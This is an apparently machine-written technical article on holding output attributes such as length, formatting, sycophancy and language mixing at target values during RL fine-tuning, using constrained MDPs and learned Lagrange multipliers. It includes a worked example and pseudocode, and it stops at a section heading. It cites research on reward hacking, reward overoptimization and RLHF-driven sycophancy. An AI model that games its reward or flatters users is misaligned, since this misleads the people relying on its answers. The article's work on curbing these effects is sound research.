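# Holding output attributes at a target during reinforcement-learning fine-tuning with learned Lagrange multipliers

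## Why fine-tuning changes attributes it was not meant to change

Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning of a large language model comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after some supervised training on example answers. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Developers use RL fine-tuning to make chat assistants more helpful and to improve a model's mathematics and programming. It also changes attributes they did not intend to change. Answers may become longer or shorter or contain more headings and bold type, and the model may agree with the user more often or switch languages partway through an answer.

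### How a training step works

Researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In each training step, the policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, and each response receives a numerical reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. For mathematics and code, it often comes from a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. The algorithm then uses the rewards to compute each response's advantage, which is how much better the response scored than expected. The update raises the probability of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words) if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

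The usual objective for a prompt $q$ and response $o$ is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(q,o)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, which is the model before RL. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's distribution has moved from it, and $\beta$ is a weight that the developer picks in advance. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that the KL term keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. When a program checks the answers instead, they see no need for the term and drop it. Mistral also dropped it because, according to *Magistral* (2025), the company's report on its first reasoning model, the policy moves far from the reference anyway and the extra copy of the model takes too much compute. Without the KL term,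 the objective does not refer to the original model.

"Better than expected" requires an estimate of what to expect. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older of the two main algorithms, learns a value function for this, typically a network about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, saves that memory. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and standardizes their rewards within the group:

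$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage. Suppose one response in a group of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0. The correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. (The division also rescales any penalty that a developer mixes into the reward.)

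Neither algorithm separates the features of a response that caused the reward from those that were merely present. If the correct response in the example was also long and full of bullet points, the update makes those tokens more likely too. Chance correlations between such features and reward should mostly cancel over many prompts, but systematic ones add up.

### What makes an attribute a nuisance

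A nuisance attribute is a measurable property of the output, such as length, that training should leave unchanged while it improves something else. A property may become one when it correlates with reward, the policy can easily learn to change it, and the designer doesn't want it to change. For example, a policy needs far less training to add three sentences to an answer than to reason better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reward compresses many qualities into one number that still reflects surface traits, and that optimization changes those traits first because changing them is easier than making real improvements.

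Correlations can't settle whether an attribute is a nuisance, though, because that is a judgement. For example, harder questions may need longer answers. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model with RL directly from a pretrained base. The base model wrote too little to reason well, so they began with a loss function that encourages long answers. Later the answers became repetitive, so they switched to one that doesn't encourage length, in order to contain it.

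### How much of the reward was length

Early RLHF papers noticed that outputs got longer and mostly attributed this to a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by training Llama-7B models with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long-form question answering with human labels), Stack (technical questions with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (dialogue with synthetic labels). Average output length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. They also grouped outputs by length into 20-token bins and compared the reward before and after training within each bin. Gains within bins made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from a shift toward longer outputs.

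The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks. On WebGPT, the outputs from before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length, so few length bins contained both. A run with a stronger KL penalty, which lengthened outputs less, gave 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

Next they discarded the reward model and rewarded length alone, using $1 - |\mathrm{len}/L - 1|$, which peaks at a target length $L$ and falls off on both sides. Simulated annotators preferred the result to the supervised model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for PPO with the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight samples from the supervised model gave even longer outputs on WebGPT and RLCD, but these won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, so a preference for long answers among the annotators does not fully explain the results.

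These runs were rewarded only for closeness to a target length, yet their average output missed it in two of the three settings. The targets were 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. Outputs averaged 118, 252 and 98 tokens with the KL penalty, and 167, 248 and 163 without it. On WebGPT and RLCD, they were therefore too short with the penalty and too long without it.

Singhal and colleagues also tried to stop outputs from growing longer during PPO. They tripled the KL coefficient, left out long samples, rescaled the reward and subtracted a length penalty. Outputs were still longer than the supervised model's in every run that trained properly, and reward was always lower than under plain PPO. With the length penalty, reward did not rise on WebGPT and Stack. Changing the reward model's preference data sometimes worked better, but not on all three datasets.

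### Where the problem stands now

Recent results on length are more mixed. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training against an answer checker with training against a reward model. On the open-ended prompts of AlpacaEval, the base model averaged 668 tokens and checker-trained models averaged about 440. Models trained on a reward model ranged from 400 tokens with mathematical training prompts to 729 with chat prompts. On mathematics problems, all the trained models stayed fairly near the base model's length. On Arena-Hard, correcting for length and markdown formatting lowered the win rates of the models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points and did not change the ranking. Style therefore accounts for a few points of those win rates, but probably not for most of the models' advantage. These results do not show that the problem has shrunk since Singhal and colleagues'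 work, because they measure style's share of a benchmark score, while Singhal and colleagues measured a share of the training reward.

Formatting moves too. RLHF-tuned models use more headers, lists and bold type than their base models, and *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) attributes this to human raters who score tidy, structured prose more highly. Raters cannot be the whole story, since Tang and colleagues saw numbered steps and section-like summaries appear in their trillion-parameter model under a reward that paid nothing for them. (Their 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to get there.)

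Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, is harder to measure than length. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews evidence that some forms of it increase after RLHF, perhaps because preference data favor agreeable answers. The paper notes that earlier work often does not establish whether the cause is the learned reward, the optimization algorithm or a combination of the two. It proposes modifying training so that agreement with the user's stance cannot increase, which sets an upper limit on agreement but does not hold it at a target value.

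*Magistral* reports that outputs in Mistral's early experiments on mathematics and code often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The outputs were coherent, but users would have disliked them. Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward whenever a classifier found that the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. This was enough to prevent the mixing, so a small fixed bonus can evidently work when the attribute is close to all-or-nothing and enforcing it barely reduces accuracy.

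After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward scored answers mentioning goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply. A constraint can only act on an attribute that someone has specified, and nobody would have thought to specify goblin frequency.

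### When the reward model is the problem

The general form of the trouble is reward overoptimization: past some point, a higher score from the reward model goes with worse answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As PPO drove the proxy score up, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

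$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL weight above). The curve peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$.

How far a policy can safely move from its reference policy depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$ for $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. The useful budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 nats of KL divergence. The experiments used best-of-N selection and a reweighted reference policy, so the constants may differ under PPO or GRPO.

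The evidence suggests that the KL term does not reliably protect attributes like length. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although they warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. They also point out that a very small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence. KL divergence adds up changes of every kind, and length may account for very little of the total. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL coefficient, average length on WebGPT fell from 230 tokens to 120, but on RLCD it rose from 94 to 97.

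Controlling length does not fix a faulty reward either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In its experiments, correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

### Drift under a correct-answer check

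Attributes such as response length drift during training even when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the direction varies. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with RL from a base model without supervised training first, wrote longer and longer responses as training went on. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B got shorter. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) describes a multimodal model whose accuracy reward rose while its answers got shorter, often to the point of being incomplete. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO reduced response length almost to zero, while the paper's own reward without its length penalty increased length without bound.

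Fine-tuning can change response length partly because correctness can correlate with length in the training data. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that one vision-language model's response length collapsed when it was trained on the dataset ViRL39k alone, but grew when a second dataset of mathematics problems was added.

The loss function can also affect response length by itself. GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the response. If two wrong answers have an advantage of −1, each token contributes −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so the longer answer is penalized less per token. Among correct answers, the division favors short ones. Liu and colleagues also found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked. When they removed it from GRPO, along with the division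 by the standard deviation, length still rose with reward but no longer grew uncontrollably, and wrong answers became much shorter.

Tang and colleagues report nearly the opposite. Length grew when the loss summed over tokens without dividing and stayed flat when it divided by response length. The setups differ in model size, response window and clipping, so the results may not contradict each other. Without the division, a long response changes the policy more in total, whether it is right or wrong, so the net effect plausibly depends on whether long responses are more often right or wrong. A normalization that keeps length steady in one run may not do so in another.

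Finally, habits learned on some prompts spread to others. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked questions that the model answered correctly every time at the start of training. Under GRPO, such questions have zero advantage and so don't push the policy to change. Yet the answers to them kept getting longer, as did answers to held-out questions. Words such as "wait" and "however", which tend to open a new stretch of reasoning, became more frequent on both hard and easy questions. Most likely, the policy picks up the habit on hard questions, where it helps, and carries it over to easy ones. Tang and colleagues saw the same growth on solved problems. In their experiments, doubling the response window from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but increased reward only marginally.

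The size and even the direction of the change that fine-tuning causes in length, agreement or the share of bulleted answers thus depend on the reward, the data and the loss function, and may vary partway through a run. A developer who wants to keep one of these attributes at a particular level with a penalty weight chosen beforehand has to guess what that change will be. Alternatively, the developer can specify the level and let training adjust the weight. The question is then whether training can hold an attribute at a specified value while maximizing reward.

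## Stating the target as a constraint and learning its multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the usual way to write a goal like "raise the reward but keep answers at 200 tokens" as an optimization problem. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book. In the description by its publisher, Routledge, a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and optimizes one of them subject to inequality constraints on the others.

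### From decision process to language model

An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. In each state the policy picks an action, collects a reward and moves on, and the aim is to maximize the expected total reward, $J_R(\pi)$. A CMDP adds cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_K$ and limits $d_1,\dots,d_K$. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

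$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,K$$

where $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is the expected total of cost $k$. A policy that respects every limit is feasible. The word "cost" suggests harm, but a cost can be any number that a program or a model can compute, including length.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition just appends it, as Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, spell out. One response is one episode. The cost usually arrives as a single number after the last token, like the reward, so the expected cost is the attribute's average over prompts and sampled responses:

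$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c(x,y)\big]$$

A constraint on length needs undiscounted costs. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms discount later rewards and costs by a factor such as 0.99 per step. With that factor, a cost at token 200 would count for only 13% of its value, and a cost of 1 per token could never add up to more than 100.

With the KL term from the usual fine-tuning objective, the problem becomes

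$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d$$

*Safe RLHF* (2023) used this form to maximize a helpfulness score while limiting the average of a separately learned harmfulness score. This setup is still the standard starting point. For example, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its algorithm on the same problem.

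An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomizes, but a CMDP may not, as Csaba Szepesvári explains in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). Suppose a model can answer a prompt in either 100 or 300 tokens and the target mean is 200. The model can meet this target only by giving each answer half the time. Language models already sample their answers during training, so they can meet such a target, but the constraint then holds only for sampled answers. If a product always picks the most probable token, its answers could have a different average length.

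### Limits, targets and bands

Most work on constrained reinforcement learning comes from safety, where an upper limit is enough because being less harmful than required is not a problem. A nuisance attribute such as length can also be too low. A policy that answers in 40 tokens satisfies "mean length at most 200", so this limit would not stop answers from shrinking, as they do under some rewards for correct answers.

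Keeping the attribute from going too high or too low requires either an equality constraint, $J_C(\pi)=d$, or a band, $d_{\mathrm{lo}}\le J_C(\pi)\le d_{\mathrm{hi}}$. Both fit the CMDP framework, since an equality can be written as two inequalities, $J_C\le d$ and $-J_C\le -d$. A band makes sense when the exact value is unimportant, and it usually reduces reward less than an equality does.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested lower limits, upper limits and equalities on two scores of a small dialogue model, GPT-2. One score was METEOR, which compares the wording of a reply with a human's, and the other came from a classifier that checks whether the two replies have the same intent. With lower limits, the policy roughly reached both, but its intent score continued to rise past the limit. With upper limits, both scores stayed below them. With equalities, both ended close to their targets. Each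 type of constraint was therefore at least roughly satisfied, but the three setups also differed in what they maximized, so this is not a clean comparison of constraint types.

### Averages over prompts can hide a lot

A constraint on the average over all prompts lets one response make up for another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model gives two responses with harmfulness scores of −10 and 5, where any score above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint even though half its responses are unsafe.

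In the RePO experiments, Llama 3.2-3B trained with the Safe RLHF method had an average cost of −6.92, far below the limit of 0, yet 23% of its responses were still unsafe according to the same cost model. RePO penalizes only the positive part of each response's cost, so very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. It cut the unsafe share to 9%. It also lowered the average cost to −12.43, so some of the improvement probably came from stronger enforcement overall.

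For length, constraining every response makes sense only as a limit or a wide band, since it would be absurd to require exactly 200 tokens from every answer. Even for harm, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues against constraining every sample, because the worst violation would then dominate the optimization and make it brittle. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions two other ways to go beyond constraining the average: requiring the constraint to hold with high confidence, and imposing a dominance condition on the whole distribution of costs.

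A constraint on each prompt's average length lies in between. It would let a proof run long and a greeting stay short, keeping each at its average length under the reference policy. That is probably closest to what developers mean when they want length left alone, but it needs a separate target and multiplier for every prompt. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* calls such prompt-by-prompt tuning tedious, and averages over eight responses per prompt would also be noisy. A simpler compromise is to set the cost to the response's length minus the reference policy's mean length on that prompt, and hold its average at zero. The constraint then no longer depends on which prompts are in the batch, but long answers to some prompts can still offset short answers to others.

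### Amounts and rates

The cost can measure an amount, such as the number of tokens, or it can be an indicator $I$ that equals 1 when something happens and 0 otherwise. Roy and colleagues recommend indicators because their average is a rate, and a limit such as "at most 1% of the time" is easy to specify without knowing the typical size of a cost. They cite earlier work on simulated robots in which the robots first had to be trained without constraints to find the expected range of costs. With an indicator, the designer can also require a behavior instead of forbidding it by replacing $I$ with $1-I$.

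Their experiments used video-game characters and counted time steps. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to GRPO. They use one indicator per whole response and estimate the rate as the indicator's average over the batch. This suits attributes such as "contains a bulleted list" and "switches language".

An indicator cost loses information about length. If the cost is 1 for answers over 300 tokens, an answer of 301 tokens counts the same as one of 3,000, and the policy can lower the rate by shortening answers that are just over the threshold. If the cost is the token count instead, a single answer of 10,000 tokens can shift the average of a whole batch. A developer concerned about both problems could constrain both the mean and the rate, which requires a second multiplier.

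### What an unchanged mean permits

Suppose the reference policy's answer lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50. During training, half the answers grow by 100 tokens and the other half shrink by 100. The mean is still 200, so an equality constraint on the mean is still satisfied. But users would notice the change, because the standard deviation has risen from 50 to 112 and the share of answers outside 100 to 300 tokens has risen from about 5% to 50%.

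A second constraint could fix the variance by holding the average of $(\text{length}-200)^2$ at 2,500. Another option is to divide lengths into bins and hold the share of answers in each bin at a target. With $K$ bins this takes $K-1$ rate constraints, since the last share follows from the others, and it fixes the whole distribution up to the width of the bins.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, constrain a whole distribution directly. They study the mix of perspectives in a model's answers to questions on which reasonable people differ. A developer specifies a target mix $q$, and the policy maximizes the KL-regularized reward subject to

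$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\le\varepsilon$$

where $p$ is the mix that the policy produces for a prompt and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. They prove that the best policy changes only how often each perspective appears. Within a perspective, the distribution of responses is the same as under ordinary reward maximization. If the categories were length bins instead of perspectives, training would improve the answers in each bin and leave the bins' shares alone, which is close to an ideal outcome for a nuisance attribute.

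In practice they relax the problem twice. Estimating the mix for a single prompt takes many samples, so they pool the ratings from all relevant prompts. They defend this on the merits as well: nobody needs a model to change its stance each time it hears the same question, as long as the stances appear in the right proportions across questions. They also replace the constraint with a penalty of fixed weight $\rho$ on the divergence. In the per-prompt theory, the resulting mix is

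$$p(s)\;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{RL}}(s)^{1-w}\,q(s)^{w},\qquad w=\frac{\rho}{\beta+\rho}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the mix that reward maximization alone would give. If that is 90% to 10%, the target is 50–50 and the two weights are equal, the result is 75% to 25%. The fixed penalty moves the mix toward the target but does not reach it. The paper's training experiments are preliminary, with two settings on one 8-billion-parameter model. In both, the mix moved closer to its target while training concentrated answers on the perspective it rewarded along a different dimension.

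### The Lagrangian and its two updates

Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and GRPO maximize one number and have no built-in way to respect a constraint. The Lagrangian folds the constraint into that number. For one upper limit and a multiplier $m\ge 0$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,m)=J(\pi)-m\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

where $J$ is the expected reward minus the KL term. Imagine that for each policy, an adversary picks the $m$ that makes $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the adversary can drive $\mathcal{L}$ to minus infinity with an ever larger $m$. If the policy stays below the limit, the adversary's best choice is $m=0$, which leaves $J(\pi)$. Maximizing over policies against this adversary is therefore the same as solving the original problem:

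$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{m\ge 0}\;\mathcal{L}(\pi,m)$$

A primal-dual method approaches the solution by taking turns. With $m$ fixed, the term $md$ is a constant that doesn't affect the best policy, so the policy update is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward $r-mc$. With the policy fixed, the derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $m$ is $-(J_C(\pi)-d)$. A step downhill, followed by a clip at zero, gives the rule in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning:

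$$m\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;m+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the dual step size. The multiplier rises when length is above the limit and falls, to a minimum of zero, when length is below it. Once the multiplier reaches zero, nothing in the constraint prevents the policy from making answers arbitrarily short.

An equality removes the clip. The bracket must now be zero, so the adversary needs to be able to punish errors in both directions, and $m$ may take either sign:

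$$m\leftarrow m+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$$

A positive $m$ penalizes length and a negative $m$ rewards it. To keep length within a band, the method uses two non-negative multipliers, one for each edge, and the policy's reward depends on their difference.

Papers scale the multiplier differently. Safe RLHF divides the combined objective by $1+m$, so that a large multiplier shifts weight from the reward to the constraint without making the whole update larger. If the multiplier can be negative, this divisor is zero at $m=-1$, and using $1+|m|$ instead avoids this. Moskovitz and colleagues pass the multiplier through a sigmoid for inequalities, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and through a hyperbolic tangent for equalities, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Roy and colleagues use a softmax, which makes the weights on the reward and all the constraints add up to 1. Softmax weights are always positive,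 so a single weight cannot enforce an equality constraint.

### One training step

For a single attribute with a target, a step looks like this:

```
Inputs: policy, reference policy, multiplier m, target d,
        KL weight beta, dual step size eta

1. Sample a batch of prompts, and several responses to each
   from the current policy.
2. For each response i, compute the reward r[i] and the
   attribute c[i].
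3. Combine them:   s[i] = r[i] - m * (c[i] - d)
4. Turn the combined scores s[i] into advantages.
5. Update the policy with the usual clipped loss and the
   KL penalty of weight beta.
6. Average the attribute over the batch:   c_mean = mean(c)
7. Update the multiplier:
      target:        m = m + eta * (c_mean - d)
      upper limit:   m = max(0, m + eta * (c_mean - d))
```

The method adds very little computation when a program measures the attribute, because training already produces the responses and rewards. Step 4 needs care under GRPO, because GRPO's standardization rescales the reward and the penalty together.

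The batch average in step 6 is only an estimate. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the average of 512 independent responses has a standard error of about 2.2 tokens. If the batch instead contains eight responses to each of 64 prompts, and responses to the same prompt have similar lengths, the standard error can approach 6 tokens. Safe RLHF smooths the estimate with a moving average of the cost. Moskovitz and colleagues first used a learned value function to predict the scores, but its errors early in training moved the multipliers the wrong way, so they switched to the sampled responses' actual scores.

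Sources differ on how fast the multiplier should move relative to the policy. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the policy adapts quickly while the multiplier rises slowly until the policy meets the constraint. Szepesvári's post motivates the opposite, a fast multiplier and a slow policy. OmniSafe's documentation warns that results are sensitive to the multiplier's step size and starting value. Values that are too large reduce reward, and values that are too small lead the policy to violate the constraint. A badly chosen step size can also make the multiplier oscillate.

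### A worked example

Take the same reference policy, with normally distributed lengths of mean 200 and standard deviation 50. Suppose the reward rises by 0.002 per token, whatever else it depends on being unrelated to length, and the KL weight is $\beta=0.1$. For a fixed multiplier $m$, the KL-regularized problem has a known solution, which Dierking and colleagues also use. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by an exponential factor:

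$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-m\,c(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each token of length $\ell$ adds $0.002-m$ to the exponent's numerator, so the new distribution of lengths is

$$p^*(\ell)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ell-200)^2}{2\cdot 2500}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{(0.002-m)\,\ell}{0.1}\right)$$

Completing the square shows that this is again a normal distribution with standard deviation 50. Only the mean has moved:

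$$\text{mean length}=200+\frac{2500\,(0.002-m)}{0.1}$$

At $m=0$, nothing opposes the reward's effect on length, and the mean drifts to 250 tokens. At $m=0.002$, the mean is 200. The multiplier is a penalty per token, and at 0.002 it exactly cancels what the reward adds for one more token. Length then makes no difference to the combined score, so training doesn't push it in either direction. The policy can still improve on everything else that the reward measures.

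The multiplier also shows how much relaxing the target would raise the best achievable objective. If the developer allowed a mean of 201 tokens, the objective would rise by about 0.002. A multiplier that settles at a high value is a sign that meeting the target lowers the objective substantially.

The KL weight $\beta$ affects the drift but not the multiplier needed to correct it. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 would push the unconstrained mean to 300 tokens, and a multiplier of 0.002 would still bring it back to 200. This holds only because the target equals the reference policy's own mean. For any other target $d$, the required multiplier depends on $\beta$, and at $\beta=0.1$ it is $(250-d)/25{,}000$. A target of 150 tokens requires a multiplier of 0.004, and a target of 275 requires −0.001, which acts as a small reward per token.

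Suppose the multiplier starts at zero, the dual step size is 0.00001, and the policy reaches its optimum between multiplier updates. The first error is 50 tokens, so $m$ becomes 0.0005 and the mean length falls to 237.5 tokens. The next two updates bring it to 228 and 221, and after ten updates it is within 3 tokens of the target. Real training would take longer because the policy takes only a small step each time. The dual step size is so small because length is measured in tokens. If length were measured in hundreds of tokens, the correct multiplier would be 0.2, and the dual step size would have to be 10,000 times larger to give the same behavior.

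The table gives the mean length at the optimum for three rewards, each with no constraint, with an upper limit of 200, and with a target of 200.

| Reward per extra token | No constraint | Limit of 200 | Target of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.002 | 250 | 200 ($m=0.002$) | 200 ($m=0.002$) |
| −0.002 | 150 | 150 ($m=0$) | 200 ($m=-0.002$) |
| +0.004 on half the prompts, −0.004 on the rest | 200 | 200 ($m=0$) | 200 ($m=0$) |

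When the reward favors short answers, the limit has no effect, and only a signed multiplier brings the length back up. In the last row, neither constraint has any effect. Answers average 300 tokens on half the prompts and 100 on the other half, so the overall mean stays at 200 and the multiplier stays at zero. This is the same spread that the mean constraint did not detect earlier, and a reward that favors detail on technical questions and brevity in casual chat could plausibly produce it.

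With a KL term, a developer who knew the right multiplier in the example could simply fix it at 0.002, because each value of $m$ has exactly one best policy. Without a KL term, the policy would lengthen its answers as far as it could at any multiplier below 0.002 and shorten them as far as it could at any multiplier above it. At exactly 0.002, every length would be equally good. Szepesvári illustrates the general point with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves at random, every strategy earns zero on average, including "always rock", but only the random strategy remains safe if the opponent can respond. Likewise, many policies can be optimal at the correct multiplier while violating the constraint, and a multiplier that keeps adjusting penalizes them. This matters for the many recent runs with correct-answer rewards that drop the KL term. In practice, small learning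 rates and finite training may keep the policy from jumping between extremes, but the theory no longer guarantees that a fixed multiplier will hold the target.

### Where the target comes from

For a nuisance attribute, the natural target is the reference policy's own value. It is easy to measure, and the reference policy shows that it can be met. If the targets for length, bullet points and politeness all come from the same model, they are also compatible, because that model meets all of them at once. Training starts with no error, so the multiplier has to change only as the reward begins to shift the attribute. But the measurement must use the training run's prompts and sampling settings, because a mean taken from short chat questions would be the wrong target for a run on competition mathematics.

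A deployment budget comes from requirements outside the model, such as a company wanting 150-token answers because of cost, latency or screen size. The reference policy doesn't meet such a target, so part of the training goes into changing the attribute, and the multiplier starts far from the value it needs to reach.

A developer can also search for the value at which quality peaks. Moskovitz and colleagues did this for their two scores, periodically checking a separate measure of quality during the search. When the search started from arbitrary values, it produced pairs that no policy could reach in practice, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Starting from small random changes to the pretrained model's scores helped a lot.

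### When no policy can meet the target

The multiplier update does not distinguish a hard target from an impossible one. It adds $\eta$ times the error at every step, so if the error never reaches zero, the multiplier keeps growing in magnitude without limit. Suppose the target is 200 tokens but the software cuts every response off at 150. Responses then always fall at least 50 tokens short. With the step size from the worked example, $m$ falls by at least 0.0005 per step, and after 1,000 steps it is at −0.5 or below, which gives a bonus for length 250 times as large as the one in the reward itself. By then the reward hardly influences the policy. If somebody lifts the cutoff, the policy will overshoot 200 tokens by a wide margin while the multiplier returns to a suitable value.

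Roy and colleagues tested such a case by requiring a game character never to touch the ground, which was impossible. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced this with a requirement the character could meet and trained for another 2.5 million. With an ordinary multiplier, the weight on the constraint grew without limit, the network that estimates future returns diverged, and performance collapsed. Softmax weights kept both the multiplier and the network's errors bounded.

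A feasible target can cause a milder version of this if the policy takes a long time to reach it. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) trained agents that had to achieve a minimum level of performance, which they could not do until they had learned the task. The multiplier kept growing until then, and the paper warns that the resulting large swings can make learning unstable. Setting the fine-tuning target to the reference policy's own value mostly avoids this problem.

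Peng and colleagues' per-response penalty has this problem by design. Its weight increases in proportion to the average violation, which is never negative because safe responses count as zero. The weight therefore never falls, and it rises whenever any response in the batch is unsafe. The method needs a cap, and once the weight reaches it, the penalty is fixed. They also point out that the theory behind ordinary multipliers probably fails for such strict constraints, because it usually assumes that some policy satisfies them with some margin.

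Any bound on the multiplier keeps it from exploding but allows a failure that is harder to notice. When the multiplier stays at its bound, the attribute settles where the reward and the largest allowed penalty balance, which may be far from the target. With softmax weights, the weight on the reward also approaches 0 as the weight on an impossible constraint approaches 1. Roy and colleagues saw a similar problem even with feasible constraints. When they imposed five at once, their agent learned to satisfy all of them but stopped making progress on the task. They fixed this by adding a sixth constraint that required a 99% task success rate.

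Moskovitz and colleagues instead gave each pair of targets at most an eighth of the total training steps before moving on. Without that limit, a run often spent most of its steps on targets it could not reach. A developer with a single target can guard against this by logging the multiplier along with the attribute. If the multiplier keeps moving in one direction while the error stays the same, the target is out of reach, at least at the current learning rate.

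## Learned multipliers compared with fixed penalties

A fixed penalty adds the same term to the objective as a learned multiplier, but with the dual step size set to zero. In the worked example, a developer who knew that the right weight was 0.002 per token could have fixed it at that value from the start. Learning the multiplier therefore helps only if the right weight is hard to find, changes during training or doesn't exist.

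Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement must be met, such as a safety threshold or a memory budget. They note that on some problems no fixed weight gives the constrained solution, and that when a suitable weight exists, finding it often takes several training runs. They also object that setting a weight does not specify the level the model has to meet, so a developer can relax the requirement without anyone noticing. Their experiments cover only a one-variable problem and two small classifiers, so how much of this applies to reinforcement learning needs checking.

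### A problem that no fixed weight solves

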